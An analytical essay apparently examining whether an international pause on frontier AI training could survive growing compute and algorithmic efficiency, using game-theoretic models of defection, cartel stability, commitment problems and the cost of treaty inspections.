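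Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from their experiments to estimate that efficiency grew 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 for training runs of the size common in 2023, or about 2.1 times a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might be just 20-fold, or about 1.3 times a year. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

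*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, applies this finding to training caps. It uses the original paper's first version, which gave larger totals. With runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. A 13-month doubling time would still cut the 290-day run to about 42 days after three years, so this correction alone does not preserve the response window. But nearly all the progress at that fixed size came from the Transformer, and without it the doubling time would be far longer. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would hold better than earlier estimates implied, and that the case for also banning research is weaker.

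A defector, however, would train at a larger scale than the permitted experiments. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, a Transformer needed about eight times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. By extrapolation, even an early Transformer would need 352 times less compute than an LSTM at the scale of 2023's training runs. If a pause with a low cap had begun just before researchers invented the Transformer, they could still have discovered it, because the original experiments were small, and they would have measured a gain of perhaps 30 times. A defector who used it in a forbidden run could have gained ten times more. Inspectors who judged breakout time from permitted experiments would have greatly overestimated it.

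The defector would have had the same difficulty. Such methods can look unremarkable in small tests, so the defector would have had to guess how well one would scale before committing to a secret training run. The cap would have slowed the discovery of better methods and made both sides less sure how long a breakout would take.

Progress during a pause might also be much less steady than a yearly doubling. The switch to Transformers alone accounts for 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, and every developer would already have that gain when a pause began. Breakout time could stay nearly constant for years and then fall severalfold after one discovery. Nobody knows whether another change as large as the Transformer remains to be found. The evidence for scale dependence is thin because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters,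 and Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

Some kinds of progress would probably continue under a strict cap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that improvements useful at every size gave small models a combined gain of up to 3.5 times, while those designed for large runs made small models worse. Better training data can help small models even more. Patel and Han paired typical training recipes and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain over the period, and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together, they gave a gain of about 1.57 times a year, the slower rate in the table above. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, so a defector might not get the full benefit in a forbidden run.

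Existing AI models could also speed up research during the pause. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, describes many credible claims that AI has begun to speed up algorithmic progress, but finds it hard to tell by how much. Improving data may be especially easy to automate, because an AI system could try one data set after another and measure the results. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. He thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI progress for more than a few months.

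Nobody has observed AI research under a binding cap, so any forecast rests on evidence from years of growth. That evidence favours slower efficiency growth than the six or ten times a year in recent estimates. Even if efficiency multiplied by only 1.3 to 2 each year, the 290-day run would shrink to between 132 and 36 days within three years. The first two premises can therefore hold even if the objection is largely right, but they fail if research stops or if new methods need long testing before they work in a large run.

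Barnett rates a government's loss of control through algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of chips as difficult to reverse.

### Which chips a defector could use

A country that breaks the pause in secret can use only its hidden chips, so its breakout time can be much longer than if it withdrew openly.

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's computing capacity and a third of China's, which implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents in total.

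The table applies the formula to these quantities at the same useful speed as before, and adds a second target, a system that needs 10²⁸ FLOP. The last column assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every year while the number of chips stays the same.

| Chips used | 10²⁶ FLOP at the start | 10²⁸ FLOP at the start | The second system after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret cluster of 10,000 | 290 days | 79 years | 10 years |
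| 660,000, the central smuggling estimate | 4 days | 14 months | 55 days |
| Two million, China's implied total | 1.4 days | 5 months | 18 days |

The last two rows are lower limits, since they treat every chip as part of one perfectly coordinated run. The smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, and some known orders were for only a few hundred. A country that put its entire stock into training would also have no chips left to serve customers.

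Chips smuggled past American controls would also not necessarily be hidden from a pause, because the Chinese government may know where many of them are and could declare them under an agreement. The estimate is more useful for showing how imprecisely outsiders can count the chips. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would be about 1.5% of the central figure, and the width of Epoch AI's range is more than 130 times that number, so nobody could use such an estimate to check whether China had declared every chip. Other governments could hold untracked chips too, and Barnett warns that some might stockpile them if they expected a ban.

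Chips made after an agreement begins should be easier to track, because few factories can produce them. A secret stock of chips might therefore grow little during a pause, but better algorithms would still make it more useful, as they would any small cluster. The run that takes 16 H100s 730 days, by MIRI's calculation, would take about 91 days after three years if algorithmic efficiency doubled every year. In the extreme case Barnett describes, a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, and controls on computing power would probably no longer work.

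If a country withdraws openly, how much its breakout time shrinks during the pause depends largely on how much compute it is aiming for. A country with two million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ FLOP within days even if it withdrew at the start of the pause, so years of adding chips and improving algorithms would save it almost no time. For a target of 10²⁸ FLOP, three years of better algorithms would cut the run from five months to 18 days. If the number of chips also doubled in that time, the run would take nine days.

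## When a growing temptation breaks cooperation

A country has something to lose by attempting a breakout, even if breakouts get faster every year. The argument's fourth premise is that this loss grows too slowly to offset the growing reward for leaving the pause. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a way to compare the two.

### One round and many rounds

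Suppose two countries decide in every period whether to comply with a pause or defect by training forbidden systems. Each gets C if both comply and P if both defect. If only one defects, it gets T, for temptation, and the other gets less than P. If T is greater than C and C is greater than P, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each country does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would be better off if both complied.

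Repetition can change this, because a country that defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose both countries comply until one of them defects and then race forever, a strategy known as a grim trigger. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next period relative to this one. An impatient government has a low δ. The two options are then worth:

complying forever = C + δC + δ²C + … = C ÷ (1 − δ)

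defecting now = T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP ÷ (1 − δ)

Complying is worth at least as much as defecting when:

δ ≥ (T − C) ÷ (T − P)

A period in this game is the time a defector can profit before the other country detects the breach and responds, so slower detection lowers δ. If a government values next year 90% as much as this year, δ is 0.9 when detection and response take one year in total and about 0.73 when they take three.

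The table applies the condition to three sets of invented payoffs.

| | C | P | T | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the pause | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Overhang raises the prize | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Overhang also makes a race worse | 3 | −3 | 9 | 0.5 |

A government with a weight of 0.6 would comply in the first case, defect in the second and comply again in the third. P might fall because both countries would start a later race with far more computing power, accumulated over years, and could jump quickly to systems nobody had studied. A rising prize therefore does not by itself determine whether a pause is stable.

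Safety research could have the same effect from the other side. If it raised the value of joint compliance from 3 to 5 while T stayed at 9 and P at 1, the weight needed would again be 0.5. The condition can also be written as:

T − C ≤ (C − P) × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

The left side is the one-off gain from defecting, and C − P is what a country loses in every later period. At a weight of 0.75, the pause holds as long as the gain is no more than three times the loss per period. The fourth premise amounts to saying that the gain will outgrow the loss.

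All of this assumes that the threat to race is believable. In the third case, being left behind has to be worse than −3. Otherwise a country that discovered a breach would do better to stay out of the race, and a defector who knew this would have little to fear.

### Cartels in booms and in growing markets

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, whose members gain by keeping prices high together but could each gain more for a while by undercutting the rest. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) modeled a cartel facing demand that rises and falls. They found that cheating is most tempting in a boom, because the immediate gain from undercutting grows with current demand but the punishment does not. The punishment is a permanent return to competition, which costs the cheat its share of the cartel's future profits, and those depend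 on average demand.

Suppose a cartel has two members, each expects a profit of 10 in an average future period, and δ is 0.75. A firm can double its profit for one period by slightly undercutting the cartel's price and taking the whole market, but it then loses future profits worth 30 today. In a boom, when each firm would make 40 at the cartel's usual price, cheating gains a firm 40 and costs it 30. The cartel can survive by lowering its price until each firm makes 30.

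The model's cartels respond to booms by colluding less. In the working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), Rotemberg and Saloner also consider a cartel that can choose only between the full monopoly price and open competition. Its members compete whenever demand is high enough. Because they expect this competition to lower their future profits, they have less to lose by cheating, and the cartel holds together in fewer periods than one that can adjust its price.

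A pause resembles the rigid cartel if governments can only ban frontier training entirely or allow it without limit. They could instead let both sides make a small, agreed advance when the temptation grew, which would reduce what either could gain by advancing alone. This would be riskier than a cartel's price cut, which costs only some profit, because even a small advance in AI might cross a dangerous threshold.

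Rotemberg and Saloner found support for their model in the behaviour of American railways in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, and in cement prices, which tended to fall when the economy grew. Later evidence is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions. It did find that prices moved against the business cycle more strongly in industries with high profit margins, as the model predicts.

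The result for booms depends on the assumption that high demand today says nothing about demand tomorrow. A market that grows steadily has the opposite effect. If every payoff grows by a fraction g each period, future losses grow along with today's gain, and the condition becomes:

δ × (1 + g) ≥ (T − C) ÷ (T − P)

A weight of 0.6 is too low to meet a threshold of 0.75, but growth of 30% a period raises the effective weight to 0.78, which is above the threshold.

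Overhang differs somewhat from both a boom and a growing market. It persists after a boom would have passed, because the chips and methods are still there the next year. A pause also might not increase the rewards of cooperation, as a growing market does. If T rises while C and P stay the same, the weight on the future needed for cooperation approaches 1, and eventually no government is patient enough. The outlook is better if countries can use their new chips to run existing models for more people, since C then rises too.

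### A breakout that ends the game

The pessimistic argument is strongest when a country could gain a permanent lead by breaking the pause. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that repeated-game reasoning does not apply to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. The first country to build it might improve its systems so quickly that its rivals could never catch up. They would then have no later round in which to punish it for defecting.

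The political scientist James Fearon (1995) described the general problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Interacting repeatedly cannot make them cooperate, however much they value the future, because whoever is shot will be dead and unable to retaliate.

A small change to the earlier game shows why patience stops helping. Suppose a successful breakout gives the winner 10 in every period forever, and a failed one leads to a permanent race worth 1 per period. If the breakout succeeds with probability k, its average value per period is 10k + (1 − k). Complying gives 3 per period, so defecting is better when k is above 2/9, or about 22%. This threshold does not depend on δ because every payoff is permanent.

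Deterrence can then still work if a would-be defector expects to be stopped often enough before its breakout succeeds. A harsher penalty for failure also helps. If a failed breakout left the defector with −3 per period, it would need a success rate above 46% to gain from trying. This is another form of Iklé's distinction between restorative and punitive measures. But if breakout time falls while the response stays just as slow, k rises, and a pause that was stable when k was 15% may not be stable when k is 50%.

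The essay's other steps are meant to show that k will be high and that governments must act as if it were. In one of them, the author argues that no monitoring could tell a cheat from an honest country in time, because a research program might look like ordinary safety work until it crosses the threshold. A commenter replied that inspectors could watch chip factories and large data centres instead of software. The author accepted that limits on hardware are much easier to check, but pointed out that the dangerous threshold is a level of capability, which researchers might reach with less computing power than expected. This objection is serious if better methods make it possible to build the forbidden system on a small hidden cluster, but it is much weaker while a breakout still needs hundreds of thousands of chips.

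Another step uses minimax regret. Under this rule, a decision-maker who cannot estimate probabilities picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between what a country got and the most it could have got. According to the essay, the worst outcome of pausing is that a rival defects and wins permanent dominance, while the worst outcome of defecting is a limited penalty for getting caught, so every country should defect.

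This comparison depends on leaving out two possibilities. A country that pauses while its rival defects may not have given up a victory, because it might have lost the race even if it had also defected. And if the new system could escape human control, the worst outcome of defecting is that a country destroys itself when its rival would have complied. The author replied in the comments that the prize would then be a lottery, but that the verification problem would be the same, because nobody could tell whether a rival was using its computing power for safety research or to defect. That reply does not restore the result, because the result requires the worst outcome of defecting to be mild.

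*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, an earlier work by the same author, argued that a potentially infinite prize makes defection the better choice. With an infinite prize, any chance of success above zero would be enough to justify defecting, and no penalty could deter anyone. The later essay calls the use of infinite payoffs a mistake and assumes a very large but finite value, so the chance of success matters again.

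### Unravelling from the end

The essay also argues that cooperation "unspools from the future back to the present". Suppose everyone knows that by 2040 the prize will be so large that some country will defect. In 2039, neither side has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect then. Both can foresee this in 2038, so they defect that year instead, and the same reasoning repeats back to the first day of the pause.

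This logic is valid in the simple prisoner's dilemma, and a steadily growing temptation makes it relevant. If T starts at 5 and rises by 1 a year, with C at 3, P at 1 and δ at 0.75, the condition fails in the sixth year, when T passes 9. If both governments know these numbers, a pause meant to last indefinitely could unravel before it starts.

The result depends on both sides knowing when the collapse will come. If they know only that the pause has some chance h of collapsing in each period, the effective weight each side puts on the future falls from δ to δ × (1 − h). A government with a weight of 0.9 that sees a 10% chance of collapse acts as if its weight were 0.81, and one that sees a 20% chance acts as if it were 0.72. If cooperation requires a weight of at least 0.75, the first government complies and the second defects. Pessimism about the pause can therefore cause it to collapse,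 though moderate pessimism won't necessarily do so.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* sets too strict a standard when it states that cooperation needs a positive probability of the game going on forever. A game with a 10% chance of ending in each period will almost certainly end eventually, yet the calculation above shows that it can support cooperation. The essay accepts in a footnote that the theory allows for random endings, but argues that a breakout is different because a player chooses it. However, whether a player would choose to break out depends on the prize and the chance of success.

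A pause with a fixed end date also has a last period. Whether the pause unravels depends on what the parties expect to happen afterwards. If they expect every country to resume AI development without cooperating, each has good reason to begin a little early. If the governments plan to go on cooperating, and to exclude a country that cheated, each still has something to lose by cheating in the final year.

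### Acting before the other side gets stronger

So far the two countries have been equally strong. If one expects to fall behind, it may have a reason to act early even though neither wants a fight. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to believe it, but nobody can enforce the promise once the balance of power has changed. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it never expects the rising state to attack.

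Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the speed of the change matters as well as its size. Agreement breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. For patient states, war becomes attractive to the declining side when:

Δ × (1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning in one period, and d is the share of the disputed benefits that fighting would destroy. If fighting destroys 20%, the cutoff is 25 percentage points, so a rise of 30 points in one year leads to war. A rise of three points a year for ten years need not lead to war, because the two sides can adjust their bargain each year.

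Slow growth in one country's stock of chips looks like the second case, and governments could renegotiate as it happened. A breakout looks more like the first. The balance of trained systems can stay the same for years during a pause, as Gan notes, while the shift a successful breakout would cause gets faster and closer.

Powell's treatment of surprise attacks fits this danger better than his treatment of slow decline. Suppose each of two equal states would win half the time in a simultaneous fight, and striking first raises a state's chance by f and lowers its victim's by the same amount. A state that decides to wait gives its rival the opportunity to strike first. Peace has no stable terms when:

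2f × (1 − d) > d

If fighting destroys 20% of what is at stake, attacking first is worthwhile only if it raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to more than 62.5%. If fighting destroys half, even certain victory does not make attacking worthwhile. In the case of AI, the equivalent of an attack is a breakout. A growing overhang raises the first mover's chance of winning, while the damage a reckless race might do raises the share of the stakes that would be destroyed.

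*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, another LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which built superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage. Nobody could then hold that country to its earlier promises, so its rivals might prefer war to letting it finish. Lawfare similarly argues that a country falling behind in a race may see a preventive attack as its last chance. It suggests that the United States and China would be better off obtaining such systems at the same time.

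Fearon gives reasons not to take the model too literally. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and many of them thought that striking first brought large advantages. But he finds no sign that they thought one side would always want to attack, whatever the diplomatic settlement. They had lived in peace with the same military technology for years. He concludes that the advantages of striking first mostly make other disputes harder to settle. He also notes that a rising state can sometimes reassure its rival by giving up or limiting the sources of its new strength. In a pause, the country whose stock of chips was growing faster could agree to slow that growth.

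### When the defector would lose too

The main reply to all these arguments is that defecting may harm the defector. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, a country that builds one in secret will not control it either. T, the payoff from defecting, could then be lower than C, the payoff from mutual cooperation. A country facing those payoffs would comply even in a single round, with no inspectors and no threat of punishment. Cooperation would not unravel from a known end date, since no country would want to defect in the last period. A larger overhang would not help a potential defector, because it would only hasten a disaster that would harm the defector too.

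Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad that disaster has to be. In their model two states each choose once between racing and pausing, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both. They measure the cost of the catastrophe against the value of winning safely. Between equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas give two thresholds, using the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they examine:

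- If the catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times as much as a safe win is worth, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

For anyone who counts human extinction as the possible harm, 8.9 is a low threshold. The thresholds change when one country is ahead. If the leader would win 73% of the time when both follow the same policy, it will join a mutual pause once the harm exceeds 0.4 times the value of a safe win, while the country behind will join only once the harm exceeds 2.8 times that value. Between those two thresholds, the leader is willing to pause but the other country is not, because it sees a chance to overtake the leader.

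Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar three-way result for a contest over time. Two firms choose how fast to advance, from a complete stop to full speed, while a safety threshold rises at its own steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. They compare two outcomes, racing and pacing, where pacing means keeping level with the threshold. At a low disaster rate only racing is stable, at a middling rate both are, and at a high rate only pacing is. They model companies, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

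In one example, safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, which puts the two cutoffs at disaster rates of 0.5 and 1. At a rate of 0.9, evenly matched firms value pacing together at 0.40 and racing together at 0.34, measured against their current profits. Both would rather pace together, but neither can bring that about alone. A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens does slightly better by racing too.

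The threat of a permanent race can also keep both firms pacing in this middle range if and only if pacing forever is worth at least as much as racing forever. The temptation to race while the other firm paces does not affect this condition, because each firm sees the other's progress immediately and can match its speed, so a defector gains no head start. If the disaster rate is so high that neither firm would carry out the threat, they can pace without it.

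Fear of catastrophe restrains a country less if the country can cheat a little without causing one. An agreement would probably set its limit below the point of real danger, to leave a margin for error. A defector could use that margin to train a system somewhat stronger than anyone else's and stop before the level that everyone fears. If greater fear led governments to set a lower limit, they would also leave more room for this cheating. Fear deters such cheating most if nobody knows where the danger begins.

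### Temptation near the end of a successful pause

A pause is meant to make advanced AI safer to build. If safety research succeeds, the danger that discouraged defection shrinks, while chips and methods accumulated over years are ready to use. The temptation to defect may therefore be greatest shortly before the pause has achieved its goal.

Suppose defection and racing each carry a chance q of a catastrophe that reduces the payoff by 100. The other payoffs are the same as in the second case above, with 9 for defecting alone, 1 for racing together and 3 for complying. These figures leave out the possibility that a catastrophe could also end the game.

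| Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff of defecting alone | Expected payoff of a race | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.9 | −9.1 | None: defecting never pays |
| 5% | 3.6 | −4.1 | 0.07 |
| 2% | 6.8 | −1.0 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.62 |
| 0% | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The temptation to defect first appears when the chance of catastrophe falls to about 5.5%, and it grows as the chance falls further. At 1%, the world would still have a strong reason to wait, but a government with a weight of 0.6 would defect. Roussel and colleagues expect the same turning point in a version of their game played over time. They expect pausing to be rational until a little more safety is worth less than getting ahead of the rival.

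How long a pause spends in this range depends on its standard for ending. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want a halt to last until researchers have justified confidence that they can resume without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades. A pause that kept to this standard would continue while the danger fell from 10% to 1% and below. It would have to rely more on inspections and penalties in its last years than in its first.

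In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms can hide new systems until they deploy them, a longer delay before a rival discovers a firm's progress gives a cheating firm a bigger lead. At intermediate disaster rates, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough. With the profits and safety speed from their example and a constant disaster rate, the longest tolerable delay is 0.61 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a rate of 0.6. So when the danger is a third lower, each firm has to discover the other's progress about seven times as fast.

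They also find that faster safety progress favours pacing, because their firms may advance as quickly as safety does, so better safety research makes compliance more profitable. Under a pause with a frozen limit, the same research makes defecting less frightening but adds little to the rewards of complying until the pause ends. Governments could weaken the temptation to defect late in a pause by raising the limit in step with what researchers had shown to be safe. They would then have to agree on what counts as safe, and a country eager to restart would have reason to exaggerate how safe further development was.

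Governments act on how dangerous they believe AI is, even if they are wrong. Roussel and colleagues argue that official concern has risen since 2023, citing expert statements, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are signs of worry, but none required a government to give up an advantage it thought a rival might take.

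Two governments can also read the same evidence differently. Under the table's figures, a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would not want to defect, while one that puts it at 1% may be strongly tempted. The more worried government has to guess what the other believes, and if it guesses wrong, it may start racing against a rival that would have complied. The first country to leave the pause is likely to be the one that takes the danger least seriously, so the system it builds may be less safe than the average risk estimate suggests. A pause could make such disagreements harder to settle, because governments can't observe how stronger systems behave if nobody is training them.

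## A model of a pause agreement as computing power grows

The games described so far show how much temptation to defect a pause can survive, but they don't link that temptation to the number of chips. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* adds this link by modelling two countries that stop frontier development while their computing power keeps growing. For each point in the pause, it calculates how long a secret programme in one country would take to overtake the other. The model is the most direct formal test of the third premise, that detection and response don't keep pace with a defector's improving position.

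### A leader and a follower

The model measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can do all of a company's programming, to 1, where it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The leading country would need 18 months at full speed to get from 0 to 1. The pause begins with the leader at 0 and the follower six months behind.

The follower can advance through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader:

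follower's monthly progress = own research + (diffusion rate × gap)

Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide, because the follower has a lot to copy, and slows as the follower catches up. A leader that halts with a six-month lead therefore stays ahead for more than six months.

The model's figures for the lead and the speed of catching up come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China. AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from training on the output of American models and using American algorithms. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

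The lag fits the available data. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026. A follower therefore need not be much more than four months behind. The one-year catch-up time is a judgement that nobody can check, because no leader has ever halted. Gan infers the strength of diffusion from the lag and the catch-up time rather than measuring it.

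### The same gap takes less time to close

If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, its catch-up time would be:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ diffusion rate

Here u is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its initial progress from its own research. If a six-month lag takes 12 months to close, u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's initial progress. The diffusion rate is then about 13% of the gap per month.

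Under the agreement, both countries stop research on stronger systems and continue safety research. The capability gap stays the same, but each country's compute doubles every six months. The model assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts after 12 months of pause has twice the research capacity it would have had on the first day, and u is half as large. The formula gives a catch-up time of about 8.2 months. After 24 months, u is a quarter of its original size, and catch-up takes about 5.1 months.

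In the full model, the follower's research also speeds up while it is catching up. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 at month 12 and 5.74 at month 24. Extra compute speeds up only the follower's own research, not its copying, so catch-up time does not halve every year. If the pause lasted long enough, catch-up time would approach zero.

An outside observer comparing the two countries' best systems would see no change during those two years. Inspectors who kept to a fixed standard would also be misled. Detecting a breach within a year is fast enough if the breach begins on the first day of the pause. If it begins at month 12, inspectors who took ten months to detect it would still meet that standard, but the follower would have passed the leader more than a month before they did.

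### What deterrence costs

In the main example, the leader can restart at once, so the response window is as long as the catch-up time. Whether a shorter window breaks the agreement depends on what each country gains by cheating and what it will give up to prevent it. Gan assigns each country a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for controlling what follows. The countries split control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Active development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

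| What happens | Calculation | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances alone and nobody responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and get 1.0 each. To avoid this, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, which the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring up front, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance.

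The level of monitoring, m, is the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make against a cheating country. Findings come at random, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). If inspectors make a finding within that window, the other country restarts and both end up in a race worth 1.0. Otherwise, the cheating country gets 3.2.

A cheat that escapes detection gains 2.2 more than it would get from a race, while a country that complies gains 1.5 more. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of escape is no higher than 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or about 68%. Inspectors need only a 32% chance of finding a breach in time:

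m × w ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383

With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.032. At that level inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breach, but the small chance that they find it early is enough to deter one. If the window halves, the required level of monitoring doubles.

Each country also compares the agreement with the race it would otherwise face. Before accounting for inspections, cooperation gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than a race does. Each unit of monitoring lowers that payoff by 27, so neither country will accept a level above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Cooperation can hold only if some level of monitoring is high enough to deter cheating and low enough for both countries to accept. The lowest level that deters cheating equals the highest acceptable level when the window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at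 month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of cooperating, less monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout. But each country's payoff would be 0.70 after paying them, compared with 1.0 from a race, so both would refuse. Even before month 18.9, cooperation in the model is possible but not guaranteed, because two countries that each expected the other to cheat could sign the agreement and race anyway.

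### What moves the date

The main example changes considerably when a single input changes:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
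| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Full-speed development from 0 to 1 takes 36 months | 19.1 |

Each month that the leader takes to restart shortens the supportable part of the pause by about four months, because the delay uses up part of a window that is already shrinking. A government could avoid some of this delay by preparing for a restart in advance, but its rival might not be able to tell such preparations from a breakout.

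Safety research lets the agreement last longer by making cooperation more valuable. By default, the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. If the agreement requires the follower to match the leader, a 36-month pause leaves a 1.6% chance of catastrophe in the model's simulations instead of 2.3%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the table of payoffs. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for inspections. They can keep the agreement with a window of 5.44 months instead of 6.89. The requirement has to lapse if either country cheats, because otherwise it would also make cheating safer.

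Verifying safety research adds to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still lasts longer than in the main example if the total cost rises by less than 27%. The follower's catch-up time stays the same because safety research does not affect the speed of development in the model. This assumption is generous, since AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety work with work that makes systems more capable, and thinks regulators would struggle to tell the two apart.

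The leader can also lengthen the window by slowing the follower. Halving the diffusion rate, for example by better protecting algorithms from theft, raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, raises it to 13.3 months.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

These results depend on the follower being weak. In the main example, its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same level of capability, and it keeps up by copying. A follower with more compute relies less on copying, so it slows down less as it approaches the leader. The next table keeps the six-month lag and gives the follower more research capacity of its own.

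| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 | Never |

China is probably closer to the second or third row than to the first. A research pace of 13% would require only 1.7% of the leader's compute. The smuggling estimate discussed earlier implies that China had about 9% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, which is at least a tenth of what the United States had. If Chinese researchers used it as productively as American ones, the square-root rule would put their own research at more than 30% of the leader's pace. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity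 of the world's largest, which gives a pace of 26% by the same rule. On these figures, cooperation might last only a few months at the assumed cost of monitoring.

If the countries are equal in capability as well, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once, and a window that lasts until the follower overtakes has no length at all. Gan therefore asks how long a cheat would need to build a decisive lead. Suppose a lead is decisive once a secret programme has made as much progress as a country at full speed would have made in its first Δ months from the start of the pause. Because research capacity doubles every 12 months, the window at month d is:

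window = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)]

If a lead of 12 months is decisive, then 2^(Δ/12) is 2 and the bracket is simply 1 + 2^(−d/12):

- At the start it is 2. Its logarithm is 1 and the window is 12 months.
- At month 12 it is 1.5. Its logarithm is 0.585 and the window is 7.02 months.
- At month 24 it is 1.25. Its logarithm is 0.322 and the window is 3.86 months.

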